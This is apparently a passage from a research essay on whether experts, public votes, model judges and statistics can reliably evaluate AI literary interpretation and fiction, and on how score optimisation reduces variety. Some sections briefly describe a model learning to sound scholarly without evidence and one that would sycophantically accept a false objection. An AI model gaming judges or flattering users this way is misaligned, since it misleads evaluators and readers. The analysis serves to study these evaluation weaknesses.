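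Telling people to set aside their own views may not do much to make their judgments agree. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) asked online workers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech, regardless of their personal opinion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on which side the argument took but 0.12 on whether they would recommend it. The workers were not experts, and they could answer the recommendation question only with yes or no.

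Experts probably agree about support when they share a rule for what counts, as the Thai examiners did for ten of the essays. Literary scholars could adopt some such rules, for instance on how much to deduct when an answer ignores an obvious counterexample, but they are unlikely to find rules for everything.

A fairly simple trial could show whether scholars can judge how well a reading is supported, regardless of whether they agree with it. Researchers would choose one reading that a scholar accepts and one that she rejects, and write a strong and a weak argument for each. If she rated the strong argument higher in both cases, and rated the two strong arguments about equally, she would be judging how well each reading was supported. If she favoured the arguments for her own view, the protocol would have a serious problem. Even then, her written reasons could help a developer see what was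 wrong with an answer.

### Whose standards, and at what cost?

Scholars may also agree because they learned the same habits. Hershcovich and colleagues cite Fish's idea of interpretive communities and accept that professional conventions can exclude voices and make assumptions look natural. Three scholars who specialize in biblical allusion might all give the comic reading low marks for support, and their agreement would make the scores look reliable.

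The proposal would document each scholar's expertise, keep competing accounts available and let people challenge the criteria as well as the answers. These safeguards make a shared bias easier to find, but someone outside the community would still have to look for it. Recruiting scholars with different training would probably do more to counter such a bias, but it would lower agreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues faced a similar choice, and didn't have their examiners practise together before marking because this would have removed the differences they wanted to study. Hershcovich and colleagues add that translating the rating terms can change what they measure, so scores from different languages shouldn't be combined without evidence that they are comparable.

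This takes a lot of expert time. Foster and colleagues needed 4,012 scores from six assessors to mark each answer in their benchmark once, which isn't enough to show how far experts agree. Three assessors per answer would mean 12,036 assessments, or about 2,000 hours at ten minutes each. Ten minutes is optimistic for anyone who has to check quotations and explain a rating, and the revision test would add more time.

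Using one scholar per answer would save money but make the judgments much less reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained raters judged one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.49 and 0.55, while the average of three raters reached 0.74 to 0.78. If three scholars each spent twenty minutes on every answer, fifty answers would take 50 hours per model, so the protocol is more suitable for a close study of a few models on perhaps that many answers than for a leaderboard.

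### Can a model do the judging?

Using models as judges would remove most of the cost. *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on interpretations of poetry. Five Chinese poets supplied 40 unpublished poems, and GPT-4-Turbo explained each one under eight headings, including imagery, rhythm, and thought and emotion. The poets then scored the explanations of their own poems from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely correct), giving an average of 79.08.

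Four models scored the same explanations by the same rules, and all four scored more generously than the poets under every heading. Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models judge like the poets. In each prompt, they told the model to play the poem's author and gave it the poet's background, the poet's views on poetry and comments from critics. In the most successful version, the model also had to state its role before scoring. The table shows how far each model's scores were from the poets', averaged over the eight headings.

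| Model judge | Ordinary prompt | Playing the poet | Playing the poet and stating the role first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.38 | 10.52 | 6.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.61 | 9.52 | 6.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 11.88 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 8.58 | 13.59 | 6.60 |

The best prompt reduced the gap by between 23% and 57%. The improvement on a single heading could be much larger, as when DeepSeek-R1's error on rhetorical techniques fell from 11.37 to 0.62. Prompting the models to play the poet without stating the role made two of them worse.

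Even that result doesn't show that the model judged well, because the errors measure only how far a model's average over all 40 poems is from the poets' average. If a poet gave two explanations 60 and 98, and a model gave them 98 and 60, the error would be zero. A program that gave every explanation 79 without reading it would have an average error of about 1.1, far lower than any of the models' errors. To show that a judge can tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers would have to compare the scores poem by poem.

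Like the writers' ratings of story summaries, the poets' scores reward agreement with the author. All four models are now old, and GPT-4-Turbo graded its own output.

Newer judges do better when they have an answer key. Foster and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked their 17 models almost exactly as the human assessors did (rank correlation 0.988). Agreement on individual questions was much weaker (correlation 0.619), and Sol's score differed from the human score by at least one point out of two in 20.7% of cases. The assessors and Sol marked different sets of answers, which probably explains some of the difference. A judge like this can help decide which model is better overall, but it is less dependable for deciding whether a particular interpretation is good.

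Qwen3 14B, a weaker judge, gave full marks to an invented explanation of a joke that Sol scored at zero. In the question, Rob is wearing a bright, funky shirt when he gives Jane a gardener's telephone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a piece of clothing. The model being tested answered instead that Rob had bought a record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B apparently accepted this because it described a double meaning of the right general kind.

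Model judges can also be too literal. In the interview study, a speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". Human raters scored the interpretation that she was astonished at 4.89 out of 5, but the model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it 2 because she did not say so explicitly. Another speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay". The judge gave 5 to an interpretation about extensive experience as an educator, while human raters gave it 2.22. The judge was using Amazon's standard criterion of faithfulness to the text, so part of the fault lies with its instructions. But it rejected a reasonable inference and accepted a baseless one, and the Copenhagen scholars would be rating this same kind of step from evidence to claim. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether selected passages were sufficient to explain the outcome of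 a court case. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and the estimate, based on only 30 documents, was too uncertain to rely on.

Replacing a panel of scholars with a panel of models could also remove minority views. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the disputed exam answers to 26 model judges. Twenty-two scored them in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three fell between the lenient and strict examiners, and one came close to the strict examiner's marks but did not match them consistently. On all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with one another far more than the human examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Anyone who took this agreement as a sign of quality would have lost the strict examiner's view. In the Blixen example, a panel like this might report a unanimous preference for the mortality reading.

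For now, models are probably safest to use for the first of the three judgments. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the story, and a model can flag a statement that seems to contradict the story. Scholars would then have more time to judge support and plausibility.

### Answers that only sound careful

Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model can learn to sound like a cautious scholar while still making unsupported claims. Here is an invented example: "The allusion may point to mortality, though one could equally detect a note of irony, and both readings enrich the passage." This answer contains no errors and mentions two plausible readings, but it gives no evidence for either. It should therefore get a very low rating for support, although a hurried judge might reward it for being balanced.

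Foster and colleagues' results show that an answer can make a good first impression by staying on the subject and still be wrong. On questions of literary analysis, Sol gave the 17 models' answers an average of 83.7% for relevance but only 36.9% for accuracy.

Extra documentation can make this harder to notice. Razeghi uses the term "false transparency" for long explanations that look open but don't help a reader check or challenge the interpretation. His own scheme could produce them, since a model might list ambiguities in every sentence and attach a citation to each. He tries to prevent this by requiring alternative readings to differ in their conclusions, evidence or starting assumptions. A model that offered "mortality" and "the approach of death" as two readings would get credit for only one.

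The revision test is harder to pass by tone alone, especially if the scholar sometimes makes a false objection. For example, she could tell the model that it overlooked the gold in Blixen's streets, when the gold is in Revelation and Blixen left it out. A model that had learned only to sound careful would probably thank her and add the gold to its reading, while a better one would point out the mistake.

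## Do the tests used for machine creative writing agree with expert readers?

Unlike an interpretation, which a scholar can check against the text it explains, a new story has no original to compare it with. Researchers judge machine writing in four main ways. They ask experts to answer set questions about each story, let the public vote between two stories, have a language model score the story with a rubric (a list of criteria with a scale for each), or calculate a statistic such as how predictable the words are.

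Experts are slow and expensive, so most rankings of models use one of the other three. These are good substitutes only if their results roughly match experts' judgments. How closely they can match depends on how much experts agree with one another.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted a psychological test from the 1960s into an expert rubric called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which several later studies reuse. The original test measures how people think, using tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. Answers are scored on the number of ideas (fluency) and on their variety (flexibility), rarity (originality) and detail (elaboration).

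Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories instead, so they asked eight writers and teachers of writing to suggest measures of good fiction under the same four headings. They grouped the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions. An assessor answers each question and gives a reason, and the story's score is the number of yes answers.

For the first trial, the researchers chose 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and summarized each plot in one sentence. Three models then each wrote a story from every summary, about as long as the original, which brought the total to 48. Ten new experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, read the stories without knowing who wrote them, and three experts assessed each one. The table shows how often they answered yes to five of the questions and how much they agreed, corrected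 for chance.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| Is its form original? | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| Does it have a subtext? | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
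| All 14 questions | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |

The experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89% of the time. When three models answered the 14 questions, their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models write or judge.

Experts using the rubric agreed only moderately on single questions, but their total scores had a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 questions together. However, the gap between the two kinds of story could produce most of that correlation. The *New Yorker* stories passed 11.9 questions on average and the machine stories 3.1. If each expert's totals varied around those averages by about 2.5, and two experts agreed only on which stories belonged to the better group, their totals would still have a correlation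 of about 0.70. The reported correlation therefore shows that experts could tell these professional stories from these machine ones, but not that they would agree about two stories of similar quality.

### One story, two experts

An invented example shows how a total score can hide information. In the story, a woman spends a confusing night in a maternity ward. A nurse takes her baby away and brings one back, and the woman isn't sure it is the same baby. The story ends as she begins to feed it.

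| Question | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ending feel earned? | No, it just stops | Yes, she chooses this baby without knowing |
| Do the parts form a whole? | No | Yes |
| Are the turns surprising but fitting? | No | Yes |
| Does it have a subtext? | No | Yes, about whether love needs certainty |
| Is the figurative language skilful? | Yes | No, it has too many similes |
| Is it free of clichés? | Yes | No |
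| Does it balance thought and action? | Yes | No |
| Are the characters developed? | Yes | No, the nurse is only there for the plot |
| The other six questions | Three passed | The same three passed |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Each expert answered yes to seven of the 14 questions, so the average score is 7, and comparing their totals would show perfect agreement. But they gave the same answer to only six questions. They would be expected to agree on seven by chance, and Cohen's kappa is −0.14.

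Expert A thinks this is good prose without a story, and expert B thinks it is a good story in tired prose. They would give the writer opposite advice on how to improve it. A story that both experts found competent and dull could also score 7. The written reasons would distinguish the two cases, but a leaderboard usually shows only the average.

### What CreativityPrism left out

A benchmark builder who wants reliable scores may prefer to drop the questions on which experts disagree. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight existing tests of creativity, covering word games, stories, mathematics and coding, into one automatic framework. It keeps a question from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing only if the experts' agreement was at least 0.4 and a model judge was a suitable replacement for an expert.

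To check the second condition, the researchers leave out one expert at a time and test whether the model's verdicts match those of the remaining experts about as well as the missing expert's did, with some allowance in the model's favour. The model passes if it succeeds for more than half of the experts.

Five of the 14 questions were kept: the three about originality, one about the ending, and one about whether the story presents different characters' perspectives convincingly. Eight of the other nine had agreement below 0.4. The questions about pacing and surprising turns were dropped with agreement of 0.39 each, while the question about clichés was kept with 0.40. That difference is not meaningful with 48 stories and three experts for each.

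The ninth was the question about subtext. The experts agreed on it as much as on any of the 14, at 0.66, so presumably the model judge failed. The subtext question also best separated the *New Yorker* stories from the machine ones, with a gap of 78 percentage points between the human stories and those of the best model. A test that omits it can't reward a story for having more than one level of meaning, the quality that critics such as Empson and Brooks valued most. The five remaining questions also don't cover figurative language or character development, so a story with wooden characters could pass them all.

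Even the questions that survived may not measure much when a model answers them. Hou and colleagues checked their model judge only on the 36 machine-written stories. For these stories, experts answered yes to the question about original form only 3.7% of the time, so a program that always answered no would have matched 96% of their verdicts. Passing this check therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise an original form.

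Hou and colleagues also removed the story-writing tasks and the originality score from a test based on Torrance's original questions. The annotators for that test, who were computer scientists, found the story-writing tasks "very subjective to judge", and their agreement on originality was below 0.4. Writers might have agreed more, or had better reasons for disagreeing.

Benchmark builders have a good reason to drop questions that experts disagree on. If three experts can't agree whether a story is well paced, one judge's verdict is a weak basis for ranking models. But the builders could instead keep these questions and publish each expert's verdict, as researchers who study human label variation already do.

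### What do public votes measure?

Arena is a public website that ranks language models by asking people to choose the response they prefer from two models. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of votes. Voters choose their own requests and don't have to explain what they liked.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking and two others with scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

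| Creative-writing ranking | Who judges | What they judge | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | The public | Pairs of responses to their own requests | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench | Claude Sonnet | Pairs of responses to 32 set prompts, on nine criteria | 0.77 |
| Mazur | Several model judges | Stories that must include set characters, objects and ideas, on about 18 questions | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.87 means that differences in exam scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in Arena's ratings for creative writing. Models that know more may also write better, since knowing how hospitals work helps in writing a story about one. Or voters may mostly reward general competence, such as following the request exactly. The correlation fits both explanations, and either way, a buyer could get most of the ranking's information from an exam with no writing in it.

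The lower figure for Mazur doesn't make it a better measure of writing, because part of its score depends on whether a story includes the required elements, and a dull story can include them. None of the three rankings uses expert readers, so a model's rank doesn't show what an expert would think of its stories.

Researchers can also train a judge on votes. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes, the totals differed clearly, and the winner was posted later, so extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

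They trained small models on 43,827 such pairs. In one version, the judge gives each story a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely readers are to prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the story with more upvotes usually gets the higher score.

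On 2,480 new pairs, the best trained judges picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training. Training the judges to reason before choosing lowered their accuracy to 72%. These results are good evidence that a small model can learn what a particular audience likes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay. A quiet *New Yorker* story might well lose to a story like that.

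The judge did much worse on machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked online workers to compare the story the judge ranked first with the one it ranked last. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked story 41%. These pairs should have been the easiest, since the two stories were furthest apart in the judge's ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

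### Can a model apply a rubric to a story?

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested a model judge on more recent writing. They took 100 human-written stories from Reddit and had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write another 100. Readers and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told which were machine-written. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the human stories matched the readers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

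| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories | Rank correlation, human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |

The readers found the human and machine stories about equally creative. The judge gave every machine story full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores could not be used to compare the five models that wrote them. Its surprise scores for the human stories did not help predict the readers' scores.

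Part of the reason is that the judge gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. Its scores varied too little to track the readers' more varied scores, even if it judged the stories well. The readers' scores were also noisy because each story had only about two ratings. Over 90% of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. They could read the stories in Italian, which for the human stories meant reading a machine translation. The readers included academics, students and others, so the study compares the judge with ordinary readers more than with experts.

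Tutone and colleagues used a single judge, a model already well behind the leading ones, and they acknowledge that other judges may be less biased. Their results are a good reason to distrust that judge with that prompt, but they don't rule out that a current model could do better.

A more structured method has come much closer to human judgments. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, from fiction and poetry to contracts. Its judge model scores aspects of each text separately, using weights that another model sets in advance for that task. For example, a story might get 8 for coherence, 6 for richness and 4 for its opening and ending. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its content score would be 4.0 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 6.6. The final scores ranked ten models in nearly the same order as human annotators did, with a correlation of up to 0.93.

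This doesn't contradict the finding about surprise, because ranking models is easier than judging single stories. Suppose a judge's score for one story is typically off by two points. If its errors are independent, its average over 100 stories will typically be off by only 0.2, which may be accurate enough to rank the models. The same thing happened when GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers about literature against a key. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every story in the same direction, such as a bias toward machine prose, but that error wouldn't change the ranking much if all ten writers were machines. A judge that ranks models reliably could therefore still be a poor choice for comparing them with people.

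Another approach is to predict each expert's verdicts instead of applying a common standard. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, trained small models to do this on five of the 14 Torrance questions. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with individual experts' verdicts, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5, which was given one example of an expert's judgments.

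The aim is sensible, since one verdict can't match both expert A's and expert B's on the maternity-ward story. But the comparison with GPT-5 isn't fair, because the trained models use a signal that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues define from the reasons an expert wrote for the verdict in question, and those reasons may reveal the answer. The researchers also number the experts only from one to three, although ten took part in the original study, so "expert 1" is apparently not always the same person.

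### Can a statistic replace a reader?

Statistical measures avoid a judge's taste altogether. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to word i given the words before it. Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 have a perplexity of about 3.4, the same as if each word had been picked at random from 3.4 equally likely words.

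The Creativity Index measures how much of a text already exists on the web. For each length from five to twelve words, it finds the share of the text's words that aren't part of any string of at least that length found on the web. It then adds up these shares. Take the sentence "It was a dark and stormy night, and the cheese was restless." Suppose its first seven words appear together on the web and no other string of five or more does. For lengths of five, six and seven, 5 of the 12 words are new. For lengths of eight to twelve, all 12 are. The index is 3 × 5/12 + 5 × 1, or 6.25 out of a possible 8.

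Tutone and colleagues compared these and other measures with their readers' scores for all 200 stories. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity scores. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.23 with how effective readers found a story, so readers tended to find more predictable writing slightly more effective. These results are unsurprising, because a page of random words would score very well on both measures.

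These measures also differ in what they compare a text with. Hou and colleagues point out that one must always ask "novel compared to what?" One of their measures compares texts with writing on the web, another compares a program with people's solutions to the same problem, and a third calculates how far a story's meaning shifts from sentence to sentence. The second and third had a correlation of −0.25 across models, so an average of such measures has no clear meaning.

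Word-distance tests score lists of words rather than stories. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, such as "ocean", "hammer" and "justice". A program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and the score is the average distance between pairs of words. Psychologists use the test because making remote associations seems to be part of creative thinking.

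Schapiro and colleagues gave this and similar tests to 55 models and checked whether the scores predicted performance on creative tasks. The Divergent Association Task best predicted the three writing rankings, with correlations of 0.49 with Arena, 0.76 with EQ-Bench and 0.61 with Mazur. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that MMLU-Pro could predict, the correlations were 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68, still statistically significant. A test that asks for the word linking "cream", "skate" and "water" (the answer is "ice") lost nearly all its predictive power after the same adjustment, so it was mostly measuring general ability.

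It is interesting that a list of ten nouns can predict rankings on other creative writing tests, but two of those tests use model judges, and the study did not compare the ten-noun test with expert readers. The test is also easy to game. A simple program that searches for distant words scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

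### Which readers?

So far, this section has mostly treated expert judgment as the standard, and other tests have failed to match it. But ordinary readers far outnumber experts and sometimes prefer different writing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed this for poetry in a 2024 study. They collected poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present, and had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate each poet. In the first experiment, 1,634 people without special knowledge of poetry each read ten poems and guessed which were machine-written. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they judged the imitations to be human work more often than the real poems. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

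Porter and Machery's explanation is that the imitations were simpler, so readers understood them at once, enjoyed them, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. In the title of his reply, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called ChatGPT's poetry "incompetent and banal". Tutone and colleagues cite him for the more general point that human evaluation depends on the evaluators' skill.

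The design also favoured poems that work on a first reading. Someone who reads "Bare ruin'd choirs" for a minute, among nine other poems, has little chance to think of the monasteries. The study is therefore good evidence of what most people enjoy in a short online survey, but weak evidence of which poems are better. These readers would still be the right people for a company to ask about verses for a birthday card.

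*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compared expert and general readers' judgments of fiction. The 28 experts came from leading American Master of Fine Arts writing programmes, and the 516 general readers had a college education. Experts from the same group and several language models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw a human and a machine passage, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. Nobody judged their own work.

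In one condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with instructions and examples. In the other, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine passage.

| | Experts: style | Experts: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
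|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

I converted the percentages in the first row from the study's odds ratios, which can make a preference look larger than it is. When experts judged quality, the ratio was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. But each choice affects the ratio twice, because choosing one passage means rejecting the other. A ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the machine's passage in about 27 of every 100 comparisons.

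When judging quality, experts clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while general readers mildly preferred the machine passages. A leaderboard based on public votes would therefore have ranked the models above the trained writers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine passages.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar experiment but counts each group's majority vote on a pair as one result. With prompted models, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%. With fine-tuned models, the figures were 37.8% and 31.1%, and the 6.7-point gap between the groups wasn't statistically significant with 90 pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who count every reader's choice separately, found that general readers still favoured the machine by a significantly wider margin than experts did. The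 conclusions may differ because a majority vote doesn't record the size of the minority.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. An automatic detector identified 97% of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Experts liked a prompted model's passage less when the detector was more confident that a machine wrote it, while general readers' preferences hardly changed. Clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts, leaving most of it unexplained.

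The general readers also agreed with each other much less than the experts did. Their chance-corrected agreement on quality was 0.08 for prompted passages and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. With enough votes, the average of such readers' judgments will be stable, but it poorly predicts what any one of them will like.

These results disprove the idea that trained readers will always prefer human prose, but they don't show that a machine can write a better novel. The passages were short, and the writers were imitating another author, a task for which training on that author's complete works is ideal preparation. A writer who imitates others badly may still write well in her own voice.

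None of these studies asked a panel of experts to assess stories by a model released in 2026. The newest stories, in Tutone and colleagues' study, came from models about a year old, and a mostly non-expert group rated them equal to amateur fiction from Reddit. We therefore can't infer from the low scores of 2023 how experts would judge current models, and the fine-tuning results suggest that their judgment could change quickly. A new trial would not cost much. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* earned $80 for assessing four stories, and the 36 such assessments cost about $2,900 in fees.

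## Does optimising for scores make models and their readers settle on one meaning?

Developers use model judges and reward models in post-training as well as for ranking. In post-training, a judge's preferences affect what the model learns to write. Critics fear that this training makes models write the same kind of story, with its meaning settled in advance, and that people who read with a model's help will settle on that meaning too.

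These claims need separate evidence, because a model could write nearly the same ambiguous story every time, or a thousand different stories that each have one obvious moral.

### How a score becomes a training signal

Developers can get the score from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, or from a model judge with a rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used rubrics to train small models to write short fiction. One round of the standard method has four steps:

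1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt.
2. A judge scores each story from 0 to 1 against the rubric.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score. If four stories get 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the results are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the words of the first story become slightly more likely and those of the last story slightly less likely.

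The judge scores each story on its own, so a model loses nothing by writing a successful story again.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the version that existed before this training. The penalty is usually a number, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. By a standard result, the best balance between reward and penalty gives each possible text y the probability

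P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Here P_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the text y, and r(y) is the text's reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model is writing about a woman who finds a letter from her missing brother. In half of the reference model's stories she reads it, and in the other half she puts it away unopened. The judge scores the stories in which she reads it 1 point higher. With a penalty strength of β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds that she reads it by exp(1 ÷ 0.2), or about 148, so she reads it in 99.3% of the stories. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, she reads it in 73%.

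A slight preference can have a large effect. If readers prefer the first ending by 55 votes to 45, the usual formula for turning scores into predicted votes implies a difference in reward of only 0.2. With β at 0.2, the first ending's share of the model's output rises to 73%, and with β at 0.05 it rises to 98%. A reward model that predicted the vote perfectly could therefore produce a language model that almost never wrote the ending 45% of readers preferred.

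If the judge had preferred the unopened letter, nearly every story would have ended that way. Each would have left readers wondering what the brother had written, but the model would have been just as repetitive. The formula also describes only the model's default behaviour, and a user could still ask for the other ending.

### What happened with a fixed rubric

Motwani and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained to follow instructions. When they trained it further with a fixed rubric, the judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but the win rate of its stories against the original model's did not consistently improve. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, fell to 73% of its starting value. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and a few contained stray non-English text.

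They also trained several models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. The models kept getting better at their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

The proposed remedy is to keep changing the criteria during training. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, giving the newest half the total weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, also compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Entropy ended at 93% of its starting value. On a test of short fiction, GPT-5.2 chose the new stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from training with a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred the new stories 70.5% of the time.

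This is good evidence that a model can be trained on scores without losing much of its variety. The method didn't use the penalty described above, and adding one left the stories hardly better than the original model's, with a win rate of 50.5%. A penalty can protect variety by preventing the model from learning much, so the changing rubric seems better.

However, entropy measures variety in word choice and may not show whether plots or meanings stayed varied. The original model had also already been through post-training, so the 93% is a share of whatever variety remained after that training.

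### Do professional writers surprise models more than models do?

Sui, who also led the work on KRISTEVA, looked for that earlier loss in 28 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, 2026). Most of the models came in pairs, with a base model trained only to predict text and a post-trained version of it.

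Each model read a human-written story up to a certain point and wrote a continuation exactly as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then calculated how probable it found both continuations. Sui repeated this sentence by sentence, always giving the model the whole story so far, and used two main measures:

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | story, earlier words)

PMI = (1/n) × Σ [ln P(tᵢ | story, earlier words) − ln P(tᵢ | earlier words)]

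Here n is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in the continuation, tᵢ is word i, and "earlier words" are those before it in the continuation. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average surprise per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the story so far helps to predict the continuation.

Suppose a story about a lighthouse keeper continues, "He went upstairs to check the", and the next word is either "lamp" or "piano". The probabilities in this example are invented.

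| Next word | Probability given the story | Probability without the story | NLL | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| piano | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.69 |

"Lamp" is unsurprising because the story has prepared for it. "Piano" is surprising, and the story does little to predict it.

One set of stories appeared in *The New Yorker* between 2010 and 2019. The other, Tell-Me-A-Story, has 230 stories that skilled writers produced in workshops. Sui left out stories longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which apparently left only about 70 of the magazine's 504 stories.

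In every comparison, the authors' sentences had 2.0 to 3.9 times the NLL of the model's. They also had a lower PMI, so they depended less on what came before. The table shows median results for six of the models on the *New Yorker* stories. The first two columns give the ratio of the authors' NLL to the model's, and the last two give the model's NLL on its own continuations.

| Model | Ratio: base | Ratio: post-trained | Own NLL: base | Own NLL: post-trained |
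|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

Sui compared 11 base models with their instruction-trained versions on both sets of stories. The NLL ratio rose significantly in 18 of the 22 comparisons. It also rose in all six comparisons between base models and versions trained to reason.

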